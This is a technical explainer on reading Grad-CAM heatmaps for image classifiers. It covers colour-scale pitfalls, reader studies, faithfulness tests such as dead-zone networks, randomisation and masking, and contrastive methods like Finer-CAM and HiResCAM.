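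The maps can also fail to show a cell that makes the label "tiger cat" less probable. A cell that adds only to the score for "boxer" has this effect, but it is white in the signed map for "tiger cat" and blue in both the ordinary and the negated-gradient heatmaps.

### Which colour stands for evidence

The Grad-CAM calculation does not link red with evidence. In the opening figure of Selvaraju and colleagues' paper, red marks the evidence for a class in the Grad-CAM panels, but blue marks it in the occlusion panels, where blue means that covering a patch lowered the class score. Red there means that covering the patch raised the score, possibly because the patch contained another class. A reader who used the colour key for one kind of panel to read the other would misjudge which regions supported the class.

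Other researchers use red for evidence against a class. Tětková and colleagues use a scale from red for negative values through white to green for positive ones. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, also use green for positive and red for negative. They recommend printing the class name and prediction score beside every map and, if the map distinguishes positive from negative values, stating how it does so.

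### False edges in the jet scale

The colours most people associate with Grad-CAM come from a scale called jet, which runs from deep blue through cyan, green and yellow to deep red. MathWorks' MATLAB example *Grad-CAM Reveals the Why Behind Deep Learning Decisions* applies jet to the heatmap of a golden retriever and overlays it on the photograph at half opacity.

Jet is light at yellow and cyan and dark at both ends, so its lightness does not rise steadily with the value. The highest values are therefore darker than the yellow band around them, and in a greyscale copy the deepest red and the deepest blue can look alike. *Good Colour Maps* (2015) explains that these reversals in lightness disrupt the perceived order of the colours and create false features at cyan and yellow.

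On a Grad-CAM heatmap, the false features appear as rings. Enlargement turns the step between two neighbouring cells into a smooth slope. In the two-channel example, the value falls from 1 to 0 over the 112 pixels between the centres of the two left-hand cells. The usual version of jet reaches yellow at about 0.625 and cyan at about 0.375, so a bright yellow band appears 42 pixels below the upper centre and a cyan band 28 pixels further down. Each band looks like a boundary, but the value falls at the same rate across the whole slope. If a band happens to run along the edge of a tumour, the heatmap seems to outline the tumour.

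*Gyrokinetic Continuum Simulation of Turbulence in Open-Field-Line Plasmas* (2017) shows the same electron densities in jet and in inferno, a colour scale designed to match human perception. The jet version has prominent yellow edges and cyan halos that are absent from the inferno version. Jet also obscures real detail where values fall in the green and cyan range, because those two colours look similar.

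The usual remedy is a scale whose lightness changes steadily in one direction. *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) traces this principle to early research on perception and links the uneven lightness of rainbow scales to missed signs of disease in medical images. According to *CMasher* (2020), people still use jet partly out of habit and partly because its wide range of colours makes neighbouring values easier to tell apart.

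*Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) cites an experiment in which people had to find the odd plot in a set. They did best with turbo, a rainbow scale, and worst with a perceptually uniform scale of blues. The paper attributes this to colour bands, which are new visual features that the data and the scale produce together and that people use. The bands help people spot differences between plots, but they can mislead readers who take the edge of a band for the edge of the evidence, which is an easy mistake when a heatmap is laid over an object.

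### Opacity and clipping

When the heatmap is laid over the photograph at half opacity, each pixel is the average of their two colours, so readers cannot precisely match the overlay to a colour bar. The colour for the highest value turns a white wall dusty pink and leaves black fur almost black. A bright red object under the deepest blue turns dark purplish red and can look faintly warm. Lowering the heatmap's opacity makes the photograph clearer but the values harder to read.

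Sundararajan and colleagues lay their maps over a greyscale copy of the photograph so that the maps' colours don't mix with the photograph's. The overlay still obscures the photograph, so they suggest letting the reader switch it on and off, or drawing only outlines around the most important regions. A printed paper can instead show the plain photograph next to the heatmap.

Clipping gives every value above an upper limit one colour and every value below a lower limit another. In the two-channel example, an upper limit of 0.75 makes the top right cell as red as the top left one, although the top right cell contributed less than half as much. A lower limit of 1 would turn the top right cell blue. Each limit changes where the evidence appears to be, but not the network or the signed map.

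Sundararajan and colleagues clipped their maps because a few very high values made everything else invisible. They used Integrated Gradients, a method that gives a value to each pixel, to explain why a network had labelled a photograph "fireboat". On a linear scale, only about the 500 highest-valued pixels were visible, and they held just 7.7 per cent of the total value. Across 63 images and three methods, showing 80 per cent of the total would have required about 150,000 pixels out of a million.

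In the fireboat map, the highest pixel value was about 25 times the lowest value among the pixels that together made up 75 per cent of the total. If the highest pixel has a brightness of 255, the weaker one gets about 10 and looks black. Clipping at the 99th percentile reduced the ratio to about 5, which raised the weaker pixel to about 50 and made it visible, but it also made the top one per cent of pixels all look the same. Grad-CAM has far fewer values to display, but one dominant cell can hide the rest of the grid in the same way.

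### How design affects readers

Sundararajan and colleagues asked five ophthalmologists to compare map designs on retinal photographs. Two of the five graded each image for diabetic retinopathy, then saw two maps of the same underlying values side by side and chose the one that better supported their assessment.

The first comparison, on 87 images, was between an unclipped map and one that capped values at the 95th percentile and set those below the 30th to zero. The doctors preferred the unclipped map about two to one because the clipped map highlighted more irrelevant features, although the unclipped map missed important ones more often. The researchers concluded that they had probably clipped too aggressively. In the second comparison, on 51 images, the doctors preferred outlines to the clipped map, again by about two to one. They cited missed features in 31 of the 36 cases where they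 did not choose the outlines.

These are preferences, and the researchers did not test whether either design improved diagnosis. A doctor who calls a highlighted feature irrelevant may also be wrong about what the network used. The study shows that design choices alone can make an explanation more or less convincing to experts, which is a reason to be cautious about any heatmap published without its settings.

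Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50. Their 90 participants were students and people recruited online. Thirty saw heatmaps, 30 saw contour lines, and 30 saw masks, which show only the part of the image above a threshold. In each of 60 trials, participants saw nine versions of one map with different limits or thresholds and selected every version that captured the object well. The researchers chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly.

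People accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the map extended well beyond the object, but only 2.41 when it covered just part of the object. For the oversized maps, the averages were 4.24 with contours, 3.90 with heatmaps and 2.63 with masks. The researchers suggest that the extra detail in contours and heatmaps lets people discount the weaker areas. A mask gives every visible area the same weight, so people have no reason to ignore the excess.

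The design also changed how strongly people responded to a better fit. Zhao and colleagues measured fit as the area shared by the map and the object, divided by the total area covered by either. For each 0.1 increase in fit, people accepted about 0.85 more versions with contours, 0.80 more with heatmaps and 0.44 more with masks. The difference between contours and heatmaps was not significant, but people found contours more mentally demanding.

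Among the heatmap settings, the lower limit had the most influence. Raising it shrinks the visible warm region, and people favoured higher limits when the original map was too large. An author can make the same Grad-CAM result look better aligned with an object by adjusting this one setting. The participants judged only whether the map fitted the object, so their answers do not measure how faithful it was to the classifier. Zhao and colleagues used a scale that brightens steadily from dark through red to yellow, so their results do not measure the effect of jet.

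In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied colour by showing 455 people, recruited online, 16 images each with explanations from one of three methods, including Grad-CAM. Everyone saw three colour scales: a blue-white-red scale, a softer version called Coolwarm, and Cividis, which its designers intended for people with colour vision deficiency. Participants decided whether the classifier's prediction was correct, then rated their confidence, their effort and how efficiently they could use the explanation.

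Participants were right 51.4 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, although their average confidence was 73 per cent. The 78 who reported a visual impairment, most of them colour-blind, were about as accurate as the others but reported lower confidence, more effort and less efficiency. Each gap is expressed as a correlation, where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means no overlap. For efficiency, the gap was 0.25 with the blue-white-red scale, 0.69 with Coolwarm and 0.52 with Cividis, which was meant to address this disadvantage but did not remove it.

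The researchers conclude that colour affects the experience of reading a heatmap but not performance. Their tests do not fully support this, because they compare readers with and without impairments within each colour scale, not the scales with one another. Accuracy was also so close to chance that any benefit from a better scale would have been hard to detect. Jet was not one of the three scales tested, so the evidence against using it in Grad-CAM heatmaps still comes mainly from other kinds of images.

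## Whether the classifier used the warm region

Researchers call a heatmap faithful when it marks what the classifier used. Whether a Grad-CAM heatmap is faithful depends partly on the network's structure and partly on what "used" means, because a region can be important to a class score in at least three ways.

### Contribution, sensitivity and removal

A region's contribution is how much it adds to or subtracts from the class score. The gradients in a region measure how sensitive the score is to small changes there. The removal effect is how much the score falls when someone removes the region and reruns the classifier.

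In the two-channel example, the top left cell contributes 2 to the class score and the bottom left cell contributes nothing. Setting the top left cell's responses to zero lowers the score by 2, so the effect of removing it equals its contribution. But the gradients are the same in both cells, so the score is as sensitive to the empty bottom left cell as to the top left cell, which contributed most.

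The three measures differ even more when a score levels off. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* illustrates this problem, known as saturation, with a unit whose output equals the sum of two inputs until it reaches 1 and then stays there. Suppose the inputs are responses to a dog's head and tail, and each is 1. A slight change in either makes no difference to the output, so the sensitivity is zero. Covering only the head or only the tail leaves the output at 1, but covering both lowers it to 0. Together, the head and tail contribute 1, and there is no single correct way to divide that between them.

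A Grad-CAM heatmap is better understood as an estimate of how much each region contributed to the score than as a measure of how sensitive the score is to that region. The channel weights come from gradients, but Grad-CAM then multiplies them by the feature maps, so a cell where no channel responds gets zero however sensitive the score is to it. *Saliency Maps* is therefore only partly right to group Grad-CAM with the methods that measure sensitivity.

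If a network averages each feature map and then applies one linear layer, the estimate is exact at the last convolutional layer. The signed map there divides the score, apart from the bias, among the cells, so setting a cell's feature values to zero lowers the score by exactly that cell's contribution. HiResCAM, which does not average the gradients, gives the same map at this layer as CAM and Grad-CAM. A standard ResNet is this kind of network, so a warm cell in its heatmap did raise the score. This guarantee applies to cells in the grid, not to pixels in the photograph. Covering part of the photograph changes every cell whose receptive field includes it, so the score may fall by more or less than the contributions of the cells drawn there.

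In other networks, multiplying a gradient by a feature value estimates the effect of reducing that value to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant as the value falls. This assumption can fail, for example because of saturation. Grad-CAM also averages the gradients over all positions, which can introduce a second error.

### How averaging can warm the wrong cell

A network with one channel and four cells is enough to show the second error. Instead of averaging the feature map, this network has a separate weight for each position:

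$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The class score is 4 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 4, and all of it comes from the top left cell. The gradient at each position is the weight there, so the average gradient is 4/4 = 1. Grad-CAM multiplies the entire feature map by 1.

| Cell | Response | Weight | Contribution | Grad-CAM value | Value on the colour scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
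| Top left | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The warmest cell is at the bottom right, where the network multiplies the response by zero. If that response rose from 2 to 200, the score would still be 4, but the top left cell would drop to 0.005 on the colour scale and look completely blue.

The warmest cell can even lower the class's score. If the weight at the bottom right were −1, that cell would subtract 2 from the score, leaving a total of 2. The average gradient would be 0.75 and the two Grad-CAM values would be 0.75 and 1.5, so the bottom right would still be the warmest cell.

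Draelos and Carin trace the problem to Grad-CAM's use of a single weight per channel. Within one channel, Grad-CAM can only reproduce the feature map's pattern or, if the average gradient is negative, invert it. Across hundreds of channels, these errors may cancel out or add up.

Averaging the gradients can wrongly move the warm region when later layers treat positions differently, as the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 do. This error cannot arise in a network that averages its feature maps first, even if several layers follow, because the score then depends on each feature map only through its average, and the gradient is the same at every position. The retinal classifier of Sherifi and colleagues is one such network, although the cells of its heatmap need not add up to the class score.

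### HiResCAM

HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's remedy, multiplies each feature value by the gradient at the same position:

$$H_{ij}^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\,A_{ij}^k$$

For the one-channel network, this gives 4 at the top left and 0 everywhere else, which is correct. HiResCAM is also correct for any network whose last feature maps feed directly into one fully connected layer. There, the gradient at each position is the learned weight for that position, so each product is a term in the sum that produces the class score. The HiResCAM cells and the bias therefore add up to the class score, and after the ReLU, every cell that is still warm is one that raised the score.

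The guarantee covers only the last convolutional layer, and only in networks with a single fully connected layer after it. VGG-16 has three, so the guarantee applies to neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM there. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that gave clear maps for each class and had such a guarantee for every architecture. In ResNets and other networks with an averaging step before the fully connected layer, HiResCAM has the guarantee but gives the same map as Grad-CAM. Networks where HiResCAM has the guarantee and gives a different map are fairly uncommon, and Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging step for their experiments on photographs.

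They trained these networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object, and measured the distance between each map and the true contributions. For the ResNet version, Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was always zero, but the proof guarantees this, since the true contributions are the HiResCAM map.

The researchers then asked online workers to compare the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 combinations of image and class, without telling them which was which. Five workers answered three questions about each pair: which highlighted area was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which focused more on the named object. This gave 3,750 answers from 42 people. For 18 of the 20 classes, workers chose Grad-CAM more often than HiResCAM as the map that focused more on the object.

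| Class | Grad-CAM more focused on the object (%) | HiResCAM more focused on the object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 80 | 13 |
| Person | 65 | 22 |
| Dog | 53 | 26 |
| Potted plant | 40 | 45 |
| Bus | 38 | 47 |

The other workers saw no difference. So people often found the less faithful map more convincing. For one photograph, the Grad-CAM heatmap suggested that the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while the HiResCAM map showed that other parts of the image had also raised the score.

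Worked examples suggest that the shapes are bigger and rounder because Grad-CAM averages the gradient across each channel. Averaging removes the differences between locations, so a channel that responds strongly over much of the object can dominate the heatmap even if later layers use only a small part of its response.

Averaging can also make a network that uses the right region appear to use the wrong one. Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. For two lung findings, the HiResCAM maps were warm over the lungs, while the Grad-CAM heatmaps were warm over the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmaps might have rejected the network because of a fault in the heatmaps.

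### A network with a dead zone

Testing directly for false warm regions requires knowing a part of the image that the network cannot have used. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that cannot use part of the image. They started from VGG-16, removed its last pooling layer and kept a final set of 256 feature maps, each with 14 by 14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, they set all weights for the bottom nine rows of cells to zero and held them at zero while training the rest of the network on ImageNet.

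The fully connected layers of this network can use only the top five rows. Cells in the fifth row are centred 72 pixels from the top of the image, and their receptive fields extend 98 pixels below that, so only the first 170 rows of pixels can affect the class scores. The researchers call the remaining 54 rows, which cover 24 per cent of the image, the dead zone. Its contribution, sensitivity and removal effect are exactly zero.

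The network still worked fairly well. Its top prediction was correct for 66.5 per cent of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same network without the block. The right label was among its top five predictions for 87.0 per cent of the images, compared with 90.4 per cent. The researchers think the loss was small because ImageNet objects tend to be in the middle of the picture.

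They then made two sets of 100 images, with one image for each of 100 kinds of animal and an animal both above and inside the dead zone:

- STACK-MIX joins two ImageNet photographs of the same kind of animal. The top 170 rows come from one and the bottom 54 rows from the other, which leaves a visible seam.
- STACK-GEN avoids the seam. The researchers had an image generator draw one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind, then cropped each picture so that one animal lay mostly in the dead zone.

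Each heatmap was scored on how much of its heat fell in the dead zone, the part of the image the classifier could not use. The score is the square root of the sum of the squared values in the dead zone, divided by the same quantity for the whole heatmap, so lower is better. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 per cent on STACK-MIX and 21.6 per cent on STACK-GEN, with standard deviations of 13.4 and 11.6, so some heatmaps were much worse than others. Six related methods scored between 18.5 and 55.8 per cent, and HiResCAM scored zero on both sets.

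Each percentage is the square root of the dead zone's share of the heatmap's total squared values, not a share of the warm area. A figure of 22.7 per cent means that about 5 per cent of that total lies in the dead zone. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would give 49 per cent, because the dead zone covers 24 per cent of the image and the square root of 0.24 is about 0.49. The typical error is therefore moderate, but in the researchers' examples it is enough to colour an animal that had no effect on the classifier's score.

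HiResCAM made a different mistake, which was to leave out pixels that can affect the score. The gradients are zero for the bottom nine rows of cells, so its maps were blank from pixel row 89 downwards, which is 61 per cent of the image. But pixels in rows 89 to 170 can affect the score through cells centred higher up. HiResCAM highlighted nothing in the dead zone, but this is only part of the evidence about its accuracy, because a map that is blank over too much of the image also passes this test perfectly.

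Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that the problem occurs in a simpler, untrained network with one convolutional layer, one linear layer and random weights. They blocked the lower half of its feature maps in the same way. If the network has more than 20 channels, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive even in the blocked half, wherever the patch of image beneath the cell is not completely black. With random weights, a cell's total is as likely to be positive as negative, and the ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the average is above zero. The proof only covers an average over random networks, so the experiment was needed to show that the problem persists after training.

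The study shows that Grad-CAM can colour an unused region, but not how often this happens in practice, because ordinary networks do not have a whole band of weights fixed at zero. The result also does not apply to averaging networks, which give every position in a channel the same weight and so cannot have zero weights in only one band.

### Randomising the classifier

A more general test is whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and recomputed the maps. In one version they started at the output and worked back towards the image, randomising one more block of layers each time. In another they randomised only a single layer. A map that looks the same after all the weights have been randomised cannot explain what the network learned.

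In their second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of these wrong labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Grad-CAM passed both tests. Its maps changed as the weights became random, and its warm regions were more broken up for the network trained on shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation's output barely changed when the weights did, and it resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods and brought out the tiger cat's stripes, also failed, so crisp stripes in its images are poor evidence that the network used stripes.

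Grad-CAM's result depended somewhat on how the researchers measured change. On one measure, the structural similarity index, Grad-CAM's maps after randomisation stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. The shuffled-label test also used small networks and small greyscale pictures of digits and clothing, which are very different from medical scans.

Passing the test can rule out one fault, a map that ignores the learned weights, but a map can depend on those weights and still be wrong. Grad-CAM's channel weights come from the trained network, yet its heatmaps were warm in the dead zone. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that random noise does extremely well on such a test because two noise maps have nothing in common. The test therefore favours noisy methods and is unsuitable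 for ranking methods.

A faithful map should also keep some of its pattern when only the later layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues kept the first part of a VGG-16 and randomised the rest. A lake surface and a lawn that had received little weight still received little, because the early layers hardly responded to them and passed little information about them to the later layers. Randomising some layers of a ResNet-34 left the class scores similar, because skip connections carried information past those layers. A map that changed completely in that case would exaggerate the change in the network.

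The researchers also found that randomisation tests and masking tests can give opposite rankings of heatmap methods. Guided Backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test, but its maps predicted the effect of blurring parts of the image better than those of several gradient methods that had done well.

### Covering the warm region

Masking tests measure the removal effect, which is what many people mean when they call a region important. In the first Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues compared their maps with occlusion maps for 2,510 photographs. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if the two maps rank all positions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation.

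The researchers concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods, and on this measure it was. But its correlation of 0.254 is weak, so the order of colours in a Grad-CAM heatmap is a poor guide to how patches rank by the drop in score when each is covered. The ReLU may partly explain the weak correlation, because it gives many cells the same value, zero. Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation in the comparison, 0.261, but later failed the randomisation tests.

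A reader who has access to the classifier can test a particular warm region instead of relying on an average:

1. Choose the region by a fixed rule, such as all cells above half the maximum, before looking at any results.
2. Cover it, run the classifier again and record both the class score and the probability.
3. Repeat with several fillings, such as black, the average colour and a blurred copy of the image.
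4. Cover areas of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image.
5. Cover everything except the warm region.
6. Repeat the test on many images, including some that the classifier got wrong.

The fourth step is easy to omit, but it often determines what the result means. Suppose covering a warm region lowers the class score from 10 to 4. If covering other areas of the same size lowers it only to 9, the classifier probably relied on the warm region. If covering those areas lowers it to 4.5, most of the drop comes from having a large patch in the picture.

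A small drop is also ambiguous, because the network may not have used the region or may have had enough evidence elsewhere, as with the unit that responded to the dog's head and tail. The fifth step helps to separate these cases. If the score stays high with only the head visible, the head was sufficient but not necessary.

Researchers who compare whole maps usually automate this procedure with two tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from warmest to coolest and measures how quickly the class probability falls. Insertion starts with a blurred or blank image and restores the warmest pixels first. Each test plots the class probability as a curve, and the area under the curve is the score. A good map has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

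### Why masked images are unusual inputs

The classifier was not designed to handle photographs with black rectangles in them, and its response to one may have little to do with the evidence the rectangle covers. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a vision transformer that detects brain tumours in MRI scans. It correctly labelled a complete scan "tumor", but the label changed to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out parts of the scan that did not contain the tumour.

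This systematic shift is called missingness bias. Masking made the classifier more likely to label scans "healthy", even when the masks avoided the central areas most likely to contain a tumour. Someone who covered a warm region on such a scan and saw the label change to "healthy" would think the heatmap had passed the test, but covering almost any other region might have had the same effect.

Several remedies exist, but each has a drawback. Filling the gap with an average colour or a more realistic patch makes the image less strange, but Sridhar and colleagues found that average-colour filling gave inconsistent results. Training the classifier further on masked images reduces the bias, but the test then measures the altered classifier rather than the original. Their method leaves the network unchanged and adds a small linear correction to its class scores. It reduced the bias on medical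 images, text and tables, often outperforming more demanding methods. However, they fit the correction so that randomly masked images get the same label as complete ones, even if the mask hides the tumour. The correction might therefore conceal some of the real loss of evidence that a masking test should detect.

Another option is to set the feature values of the warm cells to zero inside the network, leaving the photograph unchanged. This avoids painted rectangles, but it can create internal states that no real image would produce. In an averaging network with one linear layer, it adds no information, because the change in score is the contribution that the signed map already gives.

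Current studies test more than one filling for the removed pixels. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, average-colour and blurred fillings. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least relevant pixels first, in 128 steps up to 90 per cent of the image, and replaces them with the average colour. It then repeats the test with ROAD, which estimates missing pixels from those around them and adds a little noise. If the results agree across fillings, the filling is less likely to have produced them. An average hides any disagreement, so separate results for each filling are more useful for judging a single heatmap.

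### What masking tests can reward

*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) warns that deletion can reward a map for the shape of the region it removes. For example, a black patch that follows a cat's outline removes the fur but leaves a cat-shaped silhouette, while a ragged patch of the same size creates edges that may suggest another class. This is another reason to give the comparison areas the same shape.

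The tests also give conflicting results. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) compares published rankings of CAM methods and finds that insertion, deletion, ROAD and a test that retrains the network on masked images rank them differently. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) reports that in ImageNet tests of 3,000 images each, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion scores of all the methods but the worst insertion scores.

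| Method | VGG-16 insertion (higher is better) | VGG-16 deletion (lower is better) | ResNet-50 insertion (higher is better) | ResNet-50 deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.154 | 0.065 |
| Map optimised for insertion | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.849 | 0.207 |

The last row comes from a program that Zhang and McMillan wrote to find whatever map gave the highest insertion score. Its maps were scattered fragments that made little visual sense. It could also start from an entirely black picture and make convolutional networks return a requested label in 92.8 to 100 per cent of cases, so the masking itself could create evidence for a label.

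To find out how these maps scored so well, the researchers identified the channels that had supported the prediction on the complete image. They switched off one channel at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the probability most, until it fell below half its original value. They then repeated the insertion test without those channels. The optimised maps kept 79 per cent of their score on VGG-16 and 82 per cent on ResNet-50, which means that the network was reaching the same label from the partly masked images by a different route. Grad-CAM kept only 39 and 43 per cent.

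This result is fairly favourable to Grad-CAM, because most of its insertion score depended on channels that the network had used for the original prediction. The researchers caution that their measure can rank methods but has no threshold above which a map counts as unfaithful. They conclude that doing well on tests of the output is necessary for a map to be faithful, but not sufficient.

A map that scores well may also not be useful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and µFidelity were all poor predictors of how much maps helped people in practice. µFidelity checks whether the map's values in randomly chosen patches match the drop in the classifier's score when those patches are removed.

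No single test can establish whether the classifier used the warm region, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, asks authors to report at least one randomisation test, one measure of faithfulness and one measure of stability (how little a map changes when the image changes slightly). It also asks them to name the known weaknesses of their method that could apply. For Grad-CAM, this would include a sentence on whether the network averages its feature maps before the final layers, so readers can tell whether averaging could have moved the warm region.

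## Whether the warm region is distinctive of the class

A heatmap can be faithful and still leave open why the classifier chose one class over a similar one, because the warm region may have raised several class scores at once. Suppose a network that averages its feature maps and then applies one linear layer labels a photograph "husky", with "wolf" in second place. The animal's face, its curled tail and the snow around it each fill one cell, and nothing else adds to any score. With invented numbers, the contributions might be:

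| Region | Score for "husky" | Score for "wolf" | Score for "teapot" | Husky minus wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Curled tail | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Snow | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The heatmaps for "husky" and "wolf" are both warmest on the face. The face adds 6 to both scores, but probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. The network gives "husky" a probability of 73 per cent and "wolf" 27 per cent. Setting the face's feature values to zero changes these to 71 and 26 per cent, so "husky" is still 2.7 times as probable as "wolf". The probability of "teapot" rises from about 0.01 to 3.5 per cent. The face is therefore evidence for a dog or a wolf over a teapot, but it doesn't help distinguish a husky from a wolf. The tail makes "husky" more probable than "wolf", yet its value in the "husky" heatmap is only 0.33.

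*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala, which differ mainly in wing colour. For a photograph of a grosbeak, the Grad-CAM heatmaps for the two species were nearly identical, because the blue body raised both scores. The paper attributes the similarity to the final layer, because two classes with similar weights there get similar heatmaps from the same feature maps.

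The photograph of the boxer and the tiger cat is an easier case, because the evidence for the two classes lies in different places. Selvaraju and colleagues used photographs of this kind, each containing two objects, and asked 43 online workers which object a visualisation depicted. The workers were right 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with Guided Backpropagation, where guessing would give 50. The test did not measure how well a map separates two breeds when the same animal could be either.

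### Overlap between the top two classes

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) measured how much the maps for competing classes differ. They sampled 1,000 ImageNet validation images for each of four networks and kept those the network labelled correctly. For each image, they made one map for the predicted class and another for the runner-up. They took the warmest 5 per cent of pixels in each map and calculated what share of these the two maps had in common.

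A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test then checked whether the median overlap was below 50 per cent. The test assumes that the median is 50 per cent or more, and a method passes if the p-value is below 0.05, which counts as evidence against that assumption. The last column of the table gives the results for CASE, the researchers' own method.

| Network and layer | p-value for Grad-CAM | p-value for CASE |
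|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 0.8734 | below 0.0001 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | below 0.0001 |
| VGG-19 | 1 | below 0.0001 |
| DenseNet-201, last convolutional layer | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| DenseNet-201, final normalisation layer | 1 | below 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM failed on three networks. On DenseNet-201, it passed when applied to the last convolutional layer but failed when applied to the normalisation layer that follows it.

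Williamson and colleagues attribute the pass to sparse activity. On average, fewer than 20 channels per class were active in DenseNet's last convolutional layer, compared with about 1,050 in the normalisation layer, and they suggest that those few channels are highly specific to the class. A less favourable explanation is that the maps that passed may differ between classes partly because they show so little of each score. DenseNet's last convolution produces only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, and the rest come from earlier layers. A heatmap of the last convolution therefore leaves out most of the evidence, while one of the normalisation layer covers all the channels.

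A failed significance test means that the data gave too little evidence that the overlap is below 50 per cent, which does not prove that it is 50 per cent or more. The ConvNeXt result is inconclusive because a test in the opposite direction would give a p-value of about 0.13, so the median could lie on either side of 50 per cent. The p-values of 1 for ResNet-50 and VGG-19 are more informative. In a one-sided test, a p-value that high means the overlaps were overwhelmingly above 50 per cent, and the opposite test would find a median above 50 per cent. The p-value does not show how large the overlap was, because with hundreds of images, medians of 60 and 95 per cent could both produce a value of 1.

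Passing also does not show that the maps differ much. A method can pass even if its maps typically share 45 per cent of their selected pixels, whereas two random selections of 5 per cent of the image's pixels would share only about 5 per cent. On a 7 by 7 grid, 5 per cent of the image covers about two and a half cells, so the result depends on where a few cells peak.

Heatmaps for two classes can overlap heavily and still be correct. In a ResNet, the class score is the sum of contributions from each cell of the final feature maps, plus a bias. If the heatmaps for "husky" and "wolf" coincide at that layer, the same places supported both classes. The researchers count this as a failure of the explanation method, but readers go wrong only if they take support for one class as a reason to prefer it over the other.

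### Contrasting a class with its rivals

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes the alternative as a change of question, from "Why P?" to "Why P, rather than Q?" Finer-CAM makes this change by taking the gradient of the difference between two class scores. For target class *c* and rival *d*, the channel weight becomes

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

where γ sets the strength of the comparison. With γ at 1, the three cells in the husky example become 0, 2 and −1, and after the ReLU only the tail is warm. Zhang and colleagues use 0.6 by default. The face then keeps 6 − 0.6 × 6 = 2.4 and the tail has 2, so the face is still the warmest cell. Subtracting one finished heatmap from another is a poor substitute, since the ReLU and the rescaling have already discarded the values needed for the comparison.

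Finer-CAM's gains over Grad-CAM were small but consistent. The researchers masked the warmest 5 per cent of pixels and recorded how far the probability of the target class fell relative to that of its closest rival. The relative fall was 0.192 with Finer-CAM and 0.174 with Grad-CAM on one set of bird photographs, 0.112 and 0.101 on another, and 0.060 and 0.055 on photographs of cars. Finer-CAM should have some advantage on this test, because it is designed to find the same contrast that the test measures.

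A contrastive heatmap changes with the comparison class. For an Andean siskin, ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest, but the three most similar species also have yellow on their bodies. Contrasting the siskin with each of them in turn moved the warm region to the wing, the head and the back. A contrastive heatmap is therefore hard to interpret unless its caption names both classes.

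The contrast can also disappear if the rival is too broad. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) subtracted the average score of all the other classes from the target class's score and got essentially the same maps as Grad-CAM on normally trained ImageNet networks. Most of the other 999 classes have little to do with the animal in the picture, so the "wolf" score hardly affects their average.

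Another option is to take the gradient of the class's probability instead of its score. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) explains that this contrasts the class with the other classes, weighting each of them by its probability. In the husky example, nearly all of the weight would go to "wolf".

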